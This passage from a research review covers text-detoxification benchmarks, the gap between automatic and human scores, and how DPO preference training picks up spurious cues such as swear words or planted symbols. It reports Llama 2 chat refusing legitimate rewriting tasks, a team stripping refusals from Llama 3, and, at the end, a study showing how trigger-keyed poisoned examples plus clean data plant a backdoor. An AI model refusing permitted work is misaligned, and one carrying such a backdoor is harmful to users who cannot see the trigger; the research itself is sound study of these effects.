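CondBERT turned contempt into praise in the first sentence and contradicted the writer's claim in the second. ParaGeDi did better on these two sentences, but elsewhere it turned a refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say." BART kept the criticism and dropped the insult in both sentences. It also softened "stupidly", which the deletion list had missed, so it had learned more than the words on that list. But it may have learned only a longer list of words, since related words such as "stupid" are common in the kind of text it trained on.

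### What the automatic scores measure

Logacheva and colleagues score three properties of a rewrite. Non-toxicity is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier accepts as harmless. Similarity compares the original with the output by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measuring the angle between the two lists. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Fluency is the share of outputs that another classifier, trained on judgments of what counts as acceptable English, accepts as well formed. The joint score, J, is the product of the three:

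$$J = \text{non-toxicity} \times \text{similarity} \times \text{fluency}$$

Multiplying the scores prevents a system from making up for total failure on one property with success on the others. Copying the toxic sentence unchanged scores 1.0 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency, but only 0.02 for non-toxicity, so its J is 0.02.

The formula assumes that a rewrite can be both harmless and faithful. This holds when "person" replaces "moron", but not for the claim that feminists cannot be good mothers. A faithful rewrite of that claim should fail on non-toxicity, and a harmless one should score lower on similarity. If a system gets a high J on such a sentence, one of the measuring models most likely scored it wrongly.

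### How people rated the same systems

To check the scores, six language-technology researchers rated the systems' outputs for 200 test sentences, with three raters for each output. They marked each property good or bad. The human version of J is the share of outputs that were good on all three properties. Agreement between raters was fair, at 0.64 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

| System | Non-toxicity: automatic / people | Similarity: automatic / people | Fluency: automatic / people | J: automatic / people |
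|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.46 / 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.37 |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.76 |

CondBERT and ParaGeDi tie on the automatic J score, and BART scores only slightly higher. Human judges accepted 76% of BART's rewrites, twice as many as ParaGeDi's and five times as many as CondBERT's. They even preferred simply deleting the toxic words to CondBERT's rewrites. Logacheva and colleagues report that automatic and human J scores hardly correlate.

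Most of the disagreement between automatic scores and human judgments is about similarity. The two figures in that column are on different scales, because an average similarity of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the rewrites kept their meaning, but they should still rank the systems in the same order. Instead, deletion ranks first on the automatic measure and well behind BART in human judgments. CondBERT's 0.77 is also the same as the score of the human-written rewrites in the test set. An embedding changes little when one word changes, so the automatic measure has trouble telling a good paraphrase from one that replaces "idiotic" with "very interesting".

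The same insensitivity explains much of deletion's respectable score. Deletion leaves most words in place, which keeps similarity high, and removing the listed words is usually enough for the classifier to label the sentence non-toxic. Deletion does even better on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human rewrite, scoring 61 to BART's 65. Logacheva and colleagues attribute this to the crowd workers' rewrites, which often only removed or replaced a swear word. Copying the toxic sentence unchanged scores 54. Apart from deletion, no system trained without pairs scores higher.

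The human ratings also suggest that the pairs taught BART to keep a sentence's meaning and fluency while removing the offence. People judged that 93% of its outputs kept their meaning, against 45% for word-list deletion, and that 96% were fluent, against 37%. BART was barely better at removing the offence itself. People judged 83% of its outputs non-toxic, against 79% for deletion, a difference of only nine sentences out of 200. A system that had learned only which words to avoid could therefore do about as well on the toxicity part of this test.

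### How much the training pairs matter

BART needs few pairs to reach this level. Without training on pairs, it mostly copies its input and has a J of 0.01. Training on 1,000 pairs raises J to 0.62, and training on the full ParaDetox set raises it to 0.68, so the first 1,000 pairs account for about 90% of the gain. Copying preserves similarity and fluency, so both are high from the start, and the model only has to learn from the pairs what to change.

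BART may have learned this quickly because the task is mainly to avoid certain words. But pretraining may already have taught it to distinguish insults from other words, or even contempt from other attitudes. In that case, the pairs only had to train it to use the right distinction. Logacheva and colleagues did not have people rate the model trained on 1,000 pairs, and they warn that this result needs further checking.

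The quality of the pairs matters more than their number. BART reached a J of 0.55 when trained on 1,393 pairs from ParaNMT, a collection of machine-made paraphrases, that crowd workers had checked. It reached only 0.48 when trained on all 500,000 unchecked candidates.

The two systems that Yuan and colleagues trained on human and machine rewrites of ParaDetox, both larger versions of BART, scored as follows:

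| Training rewrites | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the machine rewrites are as good as the human ones overall. Multiplying the average scores seems to support them, giving about 0.58 for the human rewrites and 0.62 for the machine ones. But the machine rewrites score higher on fluency and lower on similarity, which the product doesn't show. People may not value the two equally, and nobody rated these outputs. Some of the gain in fluency may also come from tidier capitalization and grammar. Crowd workers often kept the lower-case letters and loose grammar of the original posts, and a classifier trained on standard English will give lower scores to a model that imitates them.

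### The PAN contests

In 2024, PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis, tested many systems on the test sentences of the nine-language corpus. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) describe an automatic ranking and a human ranking in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*. For the automatic ranking, they replaced the fluency classifier with a measure of how many short character sequences an output shares with a human rewrite. They multiplied the three scores for each sentence and averaged the products.

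For the human ranking, crowd workers judged the rewrites of 100 sentences per language. They said which was more offensive, the original or the rewrite, whether the two had the same sense, and whether each read well. The table gives the joint scores of some of the systems:

| System | English, automatic | English, people | All nine languages, automatic | All nine languages, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
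| Human rewrites | 0.711 | 0.885 | 0.608 | 0.851 |
| SomethingAwful (prompted Llama 3) | 0.522 | 0.864 | 0.431 | 0.774 |
| SmurfCat (mT0 trained on pairs) | 0.602 | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.741 |
| mkrisnai (prompted GPT-3.5) | 0.475 | 0.890 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| Team cake (prompted Kimi.AI) | 0.408 | 0.907 | 0.316 | 0.654 |
| Deletion | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.302 | 0.560 |

The English results support the same conclusion as ParaDetox. Team cake used a Chinese chatbot, and people rated its English rewrites highest, slightly above the human ones, but the automatic score ranked it below deletion. This is probably because chatbots rephrase more freely than crowd workers do, so their outputs share fewer character sequences with the human rewrites.

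The automatic score was least reliable in Chinese, where the human rewrites scored only 0.201 automatically but 0.925 with human judges. On average over the nine languages, the judges still rated the human rewrites above those of every system. They also rated plain deletion (0.560) above a model that the organizers had fine-tuned on the contest's pairs (0.541).

SomethingAwful, the team that human judges ranked first, used a Llama 3 model from which it had removed the tendency to refuse. Refusals are a practical obstacle for prompted models, yet they score well when only non-toxicity is measured. In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 2 scored 98% for non-toxicity on their test, often by declining to rewrite the text, but only 20% for similarity.

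For 2025 the organizers added six languages and revised all three scores to compare each output with a human rewrite as well as with the original. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that no team matched the human rewrites on these scores. In the nine languages with training pairs, the best system scored 0.685 and the human rewrites 0.854. Part of this gap arises because the human rewrites were compared with themselves and so matched perfectly, while an equally good rewrite in different words would not.

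The revised score is also high for outputs that change nothing. Copying the toxic sentences unchanged averaged 0.475, because an output loses its credit for non-toxicity only when the classifier rates it as more toxic than the original, and an exact copy is equally toxic. Deletion averaged 0.536. The differences between systems are therefore larger relative to the range above 0.475 than to the full scale.

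The organizers replaced the previous year's human ranking with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on earlier human ratings to judge toxicity and meaning. This judge scored the best system almost as high as the human rewrites (0.812 against 0.822), and in five languages it scored some systems higher than the human rewrites. In English, the automatic score put mT0, a model fine-tuned on pairs, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini with a simple prompt (0.727 to 0.688), but the judge put o3-mini ahead (0.893 to 0.843). A model trained to imitate raters is better evidence than a similarity score, but it can also pick up the raters' habits. For fluency, no language model the organizers tried produced scores that correlated with human ratings above 0.35.

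Newer models have not closed the gap on the automatic score, at least in a language with little training data. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, tested several on Tatar, one of the languages added in 2025:

| Rewriter | J on the contest's Tatar sentences | J on new Tatar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.825 | 0.854 |
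| Tatoxa (mT0 trained on translated pairs) | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Deletion | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |

On the contest's sentences, deleting listed words scored higher than both Claude and GPT-5. Tatar readers are unlikely to agree with that ranking, given how people rated deletion in other languages. Claude and GPT-5 scored clearly higher than deletion on non-toxicity but lower on similarity, where any system that rephrases freely loses points. The human rewrites again have an advantage because they are the standard for comparison, and they scored a perfect 1.000 for non-toxicity. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether these models write worse than people or only differently.

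### A test on implicit toxicity

The contests cover vulgar and profane language, so they reveal little about harmful text that contains no rude words. Khondaker and colleagues tested such text directly. They trained their system, DetoxLLM, on pairs that ChatGPT had written. They kept toxic texts that can't be made harmless without changing their meaning, which ParaDetox left out. For these texts, the system still produces a harmless version, and a separate classifier warns the user that the meaning has changed. The main model, based on Llama 2, first explains why a text is toxic and then rewrites it.

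Khondaker and colleagues tested DetoxLLM on statements from ToxiGen that people had rated above 3 out of 5 for toxicity. Almost none of ToxiGen's statements contain swearing or slurs, so deleting bad words would achieve little. Two toxicity classifiers, one from ParaDetox and one trained for ToxiGen, both rated DetoxLLM's outputs as less toxic than those of the BART model trained on ParaDetox. Khondaker and colleagues conclude that DetoxLLM does more than find and remove explicit words.

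That conclusion is plausible, because the training data included examples in which the message itself changed. But the test used only toxic statements, so a system that rewrote every remark about a minority group into something bland would also have done well. Running the same system on ToxiGen's harmless statements would show whether it leaves them unchanged.

The other gap is in how Khondaker and colleagues checked meaning. They used BERTScore, another comparison of embeddings, which is very easy to score well on. In their main experiment, on text from several websites, even the Llama 2 chat model that kept refusing scored 84 out of 100. DetoxLLM scored 88 and the ParaDetox model 97. DetoxLLM therefore changes texts a good deal, which may be right for a polite stereotype but is a different task from rewording.

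Human raters graded a sample of outputs from the main experiment. They gave one of the top two grades, which meant the rewrite was harmless and kept the meaning, to 67.5% of DetoxLLM's outputs and 40.6% of the ParaDetox model's. For texts that could not be detoxified without losing their meaning, DetoxLLM produced 55% fewer toxic outputs than the ParaDetox model. These ratings are stronger evidence than the classifier scores, but the sample came from social media and similar sources, where much of the toxicity is explicit.

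A smaller experiment gives a more direct sign that BART had learned particular words. Khondaker and colleagues wrote 15 texts with swear words in which a symbol replaces a letter but the word is still recognizable. The ParaDetox model produced a harmless rewrite with the right meaning for 2 of the 15, and DetoxLLM did so for 12. The exact rates are unreliable with so few texts, but a model that recognized abuse by its meaning should not fail so often because of one changed letter.

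### Toxicity classifiers as selectors and judges

Much of this research uses similar toxicity classifiers to choose the toxic sentences, filter the rewrites and grade the results. Logacheva and colleagues used one classifier to select sentences for ParaDetox and a closely related one to grade the systems. Khondaker and colleagues, Pesaranghader and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all graded with the ParaDetox classifier. Khondaker and colleagues also filtered their training pairs with six classifiers of their own, keeping a pair only if at least one marked the original as toxic and all six accepted the rewrite.

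Some systems also use the scoring models to choose their outputs. With their best single prompt, Pesaranghader and colleagues got a J of 0.77 from GPT-3.5 on ParaDetox. When they ran 16 prompts on each sentence and kept the output with the highest J, the score rose to 0.89. The human rewrites score only 0.66. Selecting by J may have found some better rewrites, but it was also bound to favor those that the scoring models overrate, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

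SmurfCat, which led the 2024 automatic ranking, also selected its outputs with toxicity and similarity models. Alimova and colleagues used Tatoxa to generate 180 candidates for each sentence, then ranked them with the same kinds of models the contest uses for scoring. Tatoxa's lead over Gemini therefore comes partly from selecting outputs that fit the contest's criteria. Dementieva and colleagues warned after the 2024 contest that some teams had tuned their systems to the published scores.

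Optimizing for a toxicity classifier doesn't guarantee a high J, because J also depends on two other scores, which can fall as a result. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, started from the mT0 model that the organizers used as a baseline. They tagged every input word that was on a list of toxic words. If a classifier they had trained on the organizers' toxicity data still labeled an output toxic, they sent it back for another rewrite. Their system had a J of 0.612, below the starting model's 0.675.

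Using classifiers as judges is reasonable. Logacheva and colleagues trained the selecting and grading classifiers on separate halves of the Jigsaw data, so the grader had not learned the selector's individual mistakes. The toxicity scores also agree with human ratings. For each system that people rated, the classifier's non-toxicity figure was within about six percentage points of theirs. Some systems optimized against a classifier also did well with human raters. SmurfCat came second in the human ranking. MarSanAI used the contest's toxicity classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and people rated its English rewrites as highly as the human-written ones.

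Training the two classifiers on separate halves of the data protects only against errors they don't share. Both were trained on similar comments, labelled in the same way. If those labels lead both classifiers to miss polite contempt, the one that selects test sentences will leave it out, and the one that grades rewrites will accept it. The close agreement with human judgment was measured on sentences a classifier had already flagged as toxic, so it isn't evidence about the sentences that classifier missed.

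The human checks have a similar limit. In the 2024 contest, a rewrite received full marks for toxicity if raters found the original more offensive. One of the examples shown to raters turns an attack on a "lying crazy leader" into a remark about a "lying and selfish leader". The rewrite is still an insult, but it could earn full marks because it is milder. This is a fair standard for a tool that makes comments less rude, but it doesn't penalize rewrites that remove the rude words and keep a harmful message.

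## What learning from pairs can pick up: theory and planted cues

A model that learned a list of rude words and a model that learned to recognize contempt can produce the same rewrites, so we can't tell from ratings of the output what the training pairs taught. Preference training can be studied more directly, because the DPO loss is simple enough to work out which differences within a pair affect it. Researchers have also planted irrelevant cues in training data and then reversed them to measure how far a model relied on them.

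### Where in the text the signal starts

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the margin in the DPO loss is also a sum over tokens:

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_t \delta_t(y_w) - \sum_t \delta_t(y_l)\Big], \qquad \delta_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

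Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\delta_t$ is the change in that token's log-probability since training began.

The sentences "so why would anyone believe this person?" and "so why would anyone believe this moron?" share their first six words. Each of these words follows the same text in both sentences, so its $\delta$ is the same on both sides and cancels. The cancellation is exact and holds throughout training. What remains is

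$$m = \beta\,[\delta(\text{person}) - \delta(\text{moron})] + \beta\,[\delta(\text{? after person}) - \delta(\text{? after moron})].$$

The two terms for the question mark don't cancel exactly, because it follows a different word in each sentence. But both terms should be small, because a question mark is likely after either word.

If "person" and "moron" are single tokens, the signal is narrower still. A model computes next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Subtracting the log-probabilities of two tokens in the same position leaves only the difference between their logits. At that position, the pair therefore pushes the logit of "person" up and that of "moron" down, without directly affecting any other token's logit. Training a rewriting system such as BART is different because every word of the polite sentence contributes to the loss.

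Exact cancellation requires the two texts to begin the same way. In the ParaDetox pair that replaces "some idiots" with "Some people", the capital letter makes the texts differ from the first token, so nothing cancels exactly. Even the shared ending, "no longer believe in national sovereignty", contributes a little because it follows a different opening in each text.

Some versions of DPO, including the one used in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), also divide each text's sum by its length. The shared words' contributions then cancel only if the two texts are equally long. ParaDetox's rewrites are shorter than the originals on average, so about 14% of the shared words' contribution would remain, making those words slightly more likely.

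This arithmetic shows where the signal is but doesn't determine what the network learns from it. Many different changes to the weights would make "moron" less likely than "person" after those six words. One might affect only that word, another all rude nouns, and a third anything that expresses contempt. Comparing these changes requires describing texts by their features as well as their words.

### Relevant and spurious features

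*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simplified model. It describes each text by a list of numbers, called features. Some features are relevant, meaning they determine which text is better, and others are spurious, meaning they only correlate with the better or worse text in the training data. If the goal is a harmless chatbot, a threat would be a relevant feature and a swear word a spurious one.

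Their model is log-linear: apart from a constant that depends on the prompt, a text's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, and training can change only the weights. DPO then becomes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the differences between the chosen and the rejected text. Suppose there is one relevant feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$. Let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be their differences within a pair (chosen minus rejected), and let a bar mean the average over all pairs. As long as margins stay small, training settles where the weight on the spurious feature has changed by

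$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\overline{d_c^2}\;\overline{d_s} \;-\; \overline{d_c d_s}\;\overline{d_c}}{\overline{d_c^2}\;\overline{d_s^2} \;-\; \big(\overline{d_c d_s}\big)^2}.$$

Two quantities in the numerator can make the model rely on the spurious feature. The first is the mean difference, $\overline{d_s}$. If rewrites contain fewer swear words than the originals on average, the first training step already lowers the weight on swearing. The second is the correlation, $\overline{d_c d_s}$. Even if swearing is equally common in chosen and rejected texts, its weight can move away from zero when differences in swearing correlate with differences in harm.

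Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is generally not zero. An important exception is when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the language model reads the relevant features without error. The two terms in the numerator then cancel, so logistic regression puts no weight on swearing, given enough varied data.

Neither condition is likely to hold for toxic–rewritten pairs. The rewrite is always the preferred text, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives the worse text some chance of being preferred. A language model also detects harm imperfectly, so a swear word gives it extra information about which text is more harmful. The theorem therefore matters in practice more because of imperfect detection and the way people build the data than because of DPO itself.

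More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the averages in the formula, which depend on the source of the pairs. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in a new setting into an estimation error, which shrinks as the data grows, and an error from the changed setting, which doesn't. They also trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. It chose the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and this hardly changed between 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs.

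Relying on a spurious feature does no harm as long as the correlation holds. If every harmful text a chatbot might produce contained swearing, a chatbot that only avoided swearing would be safe. But it fails on politely worded insults, which are harmful and contain no swearing.

### An insult and a swear word in every pair

Suppose every toxic text in a corpus contains one insult and one swear word, and every rewrite contains neither. Suppose also that training lowers a text's log-probability by $A$ for containing an insult and by $B$ for containing a swear word. The margin on every pair is then $\beta(A + B)$, so the loss depends only on the sum. The formula above is undefined in this case because its denominator is zero.

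With $\beta = 0.1$, three very different models have exactly the same loss on these pairs:

| Penalty for insults ($A$) | Penalty for swearing ($B$) | Loss on a toxic–rewritten pair | Average loss on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.474 | 0.701 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.724 |

The model in the top row penalizes a polite insult and ignores the swearing in the comment about the ham sandwich. The model in the bottom row does the reverse. Both would fit a million more pairs of the same kind equally well. In this simple setup, training that starts with $A$ and $B$ at zero changes them equally and ends in the middle row. In a real network, the penalty would grow faster for whichever feature the network represents more strongly.

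Adding ties separates them, as the last column shows. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen at random. Here it could be the sandwich comment with and without its swear word, or an insult with and without a swear word. The margin on such a pair is $+\beta B$ or $-\beta B$, depending on which text wins. The loss curve bends upwards, so a negative margin raises the loss more than an equally large positive margin lowers it, and the average loss is lowest at $B = 0$. Ties therefore remove the penalty for swearing, and the toxic–rewritten pairs then put the whole penalty on insults.

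ParaDetox also contains the sandwich pair, but it always labels the clean version the winner, which raises $B$ without changing $A$. That label is correct for a system that makes comments polite, because swearing is relevant to politeness. A developer who wants a harmless chatbot could easily turn such pairs into ties by assigning the winner at random.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general version of this result: under their assumptions, ties shrink the weights on spurious features while the model still learns the relevant ones from ordinary pairs. They tested this on invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined a hotel's quality, while details such as street number, lobby size and number of employees were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 5,000 pairs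 of hotels. When this correlation was reversed in testing, the model picked the better hotel 64.2% of the time. When ties made up 30% of the training data, this rose to 86.7%, and accuracy on hotels like those in training stayed at 92%.

Ties between hotels that differed little in the irrelevant details raised accuracy only to 76.9%, although the amount of data was the same. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the larger improvement from ties between hotels that differed more in those details.

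In practice, it is hard to decide which responses are equally good. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post presenting the paper to a wider audience, one commenter objected that developers can often judge only whether a response looks good on close inspection. The reply conceded that ties cannot correct a model beyond the judgment of whoever selects them, though they can still remove its reliance on cruder cues. This is a serious limit for toxicity. A developer who used the Perspective API to find equally harmful texts would seldom get a tie between a sentence with a swear word and the same sentence without it, because the API would score them differently.

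### What a faithful rewrite leaves out

Builders of parallel corpora ask for rewrites that keep the meaning. If a rewrite does so perfectly, any harmful message is the same in both texts, so the difference in that feature is zero. The feature then adds nothing to the margin and creates no direct pressure to change its weight during training. A corpus of perfectly faithful rewrites, however large, would hold no information about which messages are harmful. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

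If a toxic comment claims that feminists can't be good mothers or wives, and its rewrite makes the same claim more mildly, DPO would teach a model to prefer the milder tone but not whether to make the claim at all. A classifier trained on the two texts separately would do worse. The claim would appear once with a toxic label and once with a non-toxic one, so the classifier would learn that the claim has no bearing on whether a text is toxic.

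Real corpora are less strict than this. Replacing "moron" with "person" removes some contempt, and one of APPDIA's expert rewriters removed a call to drag a politician from his home, so such pairs do contain information about harm. The inference is also only about what the data contains, and a pretrained model may use its existing knowledge to generalize beyond the pairs. If it already represents contempt as a single feature, lowering the probability of "moron" could make its output less contemptuous in general.

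Rewrites that change as little as possible leave fewer unrelated differences for a model to learn. If a developer instead matched hateful posts about immigrants with friendly posts about cooking, the chosen and rejected texts would differ in topic, vocabulary and probably length, and a model could learn any of these differences. A minimal edit, the smallest change that flips a text's label, keeps the topic the same and usually changes the length very little. A model can't come to rely on a feature by either route if that feature never differs within a pair. For instance, if both texts name the same group of people, the name's effect cancels or nearly cancels, and a model is less likely to treat "I am a gay man" as toxic.

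Both arguments are sound because whatever an edit leaves unchanged drops out of the comparison, whether that is a distraction like topic or the harm itself. Minimal edits therefore work better when the harm lies in the edited words. When the harm lies in the message, the edit has to change the message and leave the rest alone, but the meaning check in these corpora requires rewrites to keep the message.

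Minimal edits also can't separate features that change together in one word, as rudeness and contempt do in the "moron" pair.

### Blue diamonds as a planted cue

Unlike the hotel experiment, which used invented data with a known answer, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) planted a cue in real text. The text came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers with safety labels. The researchers kept a pair only if exactly one answer was safe, annotators had also rated that answer as better, and the same model had written both. They randomly sampled 7,000 of the eligible pairs, trained on 5,000, used 1,500 to measure the effect of the cue, and left 500 unused. They also tested on 1,023 pairs from the dataset's own test set.

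The cue was a small blue diamond symbol. The two answers in each pair contained different numbers of diamonds, from zero to eight, spread over the text. The safe answer was assigned more diamonds in 95% of pairs, and a coin toss decided which answer got more in the rest, so the safe answer had more 97.5% of the time. In one pair, a user asks for the answer key to a licensing exam for heavy machinery. The safe answer declines and suggests contacting the organization that runs the exam. It has three diamonds, while the unsafe answer, which offers a link to answer keys, has two.

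The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO, using three random seeds. They counted a test pair as correct if training had raised the safe answer's log-probability more than the unsafe one's, relative to the frozen copy. They measured accuracy with the diamonds distributed as in training, assigned by coin toss in every pair, and with the correlation reversed.

To make 2,000 ties, they took safe answers from the training data, paired each with a copy without diamonds, and chose the winner at random. They then compared ties picked at random with ties selected for their likely effect. The selection method in the table picks the ties on which a model trained without ties has the largest margins, because a tie's effect on the weights is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin on that tie. A tie on which the model has no preference therefore has no effect.

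| Ties added to the 5,000 pairs | Diamonds as in training | Diamonds at random | Diamonds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 71.1% | about 46% |
| 500 at random | — | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| 500 selected | — | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 92.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Moya, Matlia and colleagues plot the result without ties under reversed diamonds but don't state the number, which can be worked out from the other two. When a coin toss assigns the diamonds, on average half the pairs favour the safe answer and half the unsafe one, so the coin-toss accuracy should be midway between the other two. This gives $2 \times 71.1 - 96.1 = 46.1$ for reversed diamonds, slightly worse than guessing.

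A model that had learned only safety would score the same in all three tests. One that had learned only to count diamonds would score about 98%, 50% and 2%. The trained model's scores fall between these patterns, so it learned something about both safety and diamonds. Although every training pair contained a real difference in safety, the meaningless symbol outweighed safety in over half of the reversed pairs.

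With all 2,000 ties, accuracy was still 17 percentage points lower when the diamonds were reversed than when they were placed as in training. The ties considerably reduced the reliance on diamonds but did not end it, and they lowered accuracy on data like the training data by 3.5 points. A single run with a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, gave similar results. With reversed diamonds, it scored 71.1% with 500 selected ties, 63.4% with 500 random ties, and about 80% with the full set.

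Moya, Matlia and colleagues also tried using ties to repair a model that had already learned the diamond cue, by training it further. With few ties, this worked better than including them from the start. Repair with 100 selected ties gave 61.3% accuracy on reversed diamonds, against 50.3% when the ties were included from the start. With all 2,000 ties, repair reached only 66.8%, against 75.5%. The repaired model's average squared margin between identical answers with and without diamonds, which should be near zero, rose from 20.7 to 24.7, compared with 0.7 in the model trained with ties from the start. Accuracy can therefore improve without the model becoming less sensitive to the cue.

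This is good evidence that DPO can teach an irrelevant cue alongside a relevant difference, but it doesn't show how strongly models rely on swearing after training on ParaDetox. The diamonds were easy to detect and nearly always present, while common swear words account for only about a fifth of ParaDetox's edits. Making ties for toxicity also requires more judgment, because deleting an insult changes the meaning, whereas diamonds are easy to remove without changing it.

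### Two fixed sources for the two halves

When the chosen and rejected texts come from different writers, the pairs contain cues that nobody planted. A popular shortcut in preference training is to have a large model write every chosen answer and a small model from the same family write every rejected one, so no judge has to compare them. Curci and colleagues studied what else models learn from such data.

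Consider any yes-or-no feature of a text, such as whether it contains bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen texts that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. If someone guesses which text is the chosen one from this feature alone, and tosses a coin when the two texts match, the guess is correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 40%, the guess is right 65% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. The difference between the models is consistent, so it doesn't average out as the dataset grows. It may also be larger within particular subjects. A pattern that appears in mathematics answers from one model and coding answers from the other could cancel out in the overall average, but a model can recognize the subject and use the pattern as a cue in each.

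Curci and colleagues tested this with a preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The original answers came from many models, and a language model had ranked them. Training on this dataset raised the average score on four tests of reasoning and instruction-following by 4.80 percentage points. The researchers then kept the prompts but had fixed pairs of models write new answers. Training on those lowered the score by 0.14 points on average, although the larger models wrote better answers than the smaller ones.

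The new data had both fewer writers and no judge, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of the two changes. In another experiment, using more models as writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. Variety among the writers therefore matters by itself, though it doesn't account for the whole gap.

Parallel corpora with machine-written rewrites have the same structure. In ParaDeHate, people on social media wrote every toxic text and GPT-4o-mini wrote every rewrite. Curci and colleagues assume that the two texts are independent, which a text and its rewrite aren't, but the formula holds without that assumption. If 60% of the toxic posts began with a lower-case letter and 10% of the rewrites did, capitalization alone would identify the rewrite 75% of the time. Using nine rewriting models, as SynthDetoxM does, makes the habits of any one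 model less useful as a cue, but the difference between human and machine writing remains because people still wrote all the toxic texts.

### Cancelling a difference in style

Another remedy uses pairs that differ only in style to counter the style signal directly. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained models to answer questions about documents they had already been trained on. The chosen text was a reference answer and the rejected text was the model's own. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in length and wording. Ordinary DPO still lowered the probability of these answers, and with it the probability of correct facts.

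Yamamoto and Kawahara had a judge model sort the pairs into those with a factual difference and those that differ only in style. They trained on the first group as usual and reversed the labels in the second. They weighted each reversed pair by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual difference. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, and the net training signal on style is $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. On a reading-comprehension test, this method improved accuracy where standard DPO did not.

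Reversed pairs reduce a spurious preference from the first step of training, whereas ties do so only once the preference has begun to form, because a tie has no effect while the model favors neither of its two texts. But the method needs the stronger assumption that the difference in style is about the same in every pair. The proof also covers only the start of training, before the model has moved away from its frozen copy.

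The same calculation could apply to swearing. If 100 rewrites all removed a swear word and 80 of them also removed an insult, the other 20 pairs, like the sandwich pair, would receive reversed labels and a weight of 4. The signals about swearing would cancel ($80 - 20 \times 4 = 0$) and the signal about insults would remain. But training would push the model towards the swearing version in those 20 pairs with four times the usual weight, including any insult the judge had missed. Judging whether a rude comment demeans someone is less clear-cut than judging answers to the factual questions Yamamoto and Kawahara tested, where a judge can compare an answer with a document.

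### Clean data can strengthen a cue

Ties and reversed pairs change what a model learns from the pairs already in the dataset. Adding harmless text can do the same by accident, and the change isn't always an improvement. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples, which an attacker might plant to teach unwanted behaviour. Each example contained a trigger, such as a particular name. The poisoned examples had little effect on their own. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the models learned the unwanted behaviour and showed it mainly when the trigger was present.

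Their explanation resembles the case of the insult and the swear word. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data doesn't determine which of them goes with the behaviour. A simple regression model attributes the behaviour mostly to the task, the larger feature. The clean examples show the task without the behaviour, so the trigger becomes the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. They present the regression model as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain everything they observed, since enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

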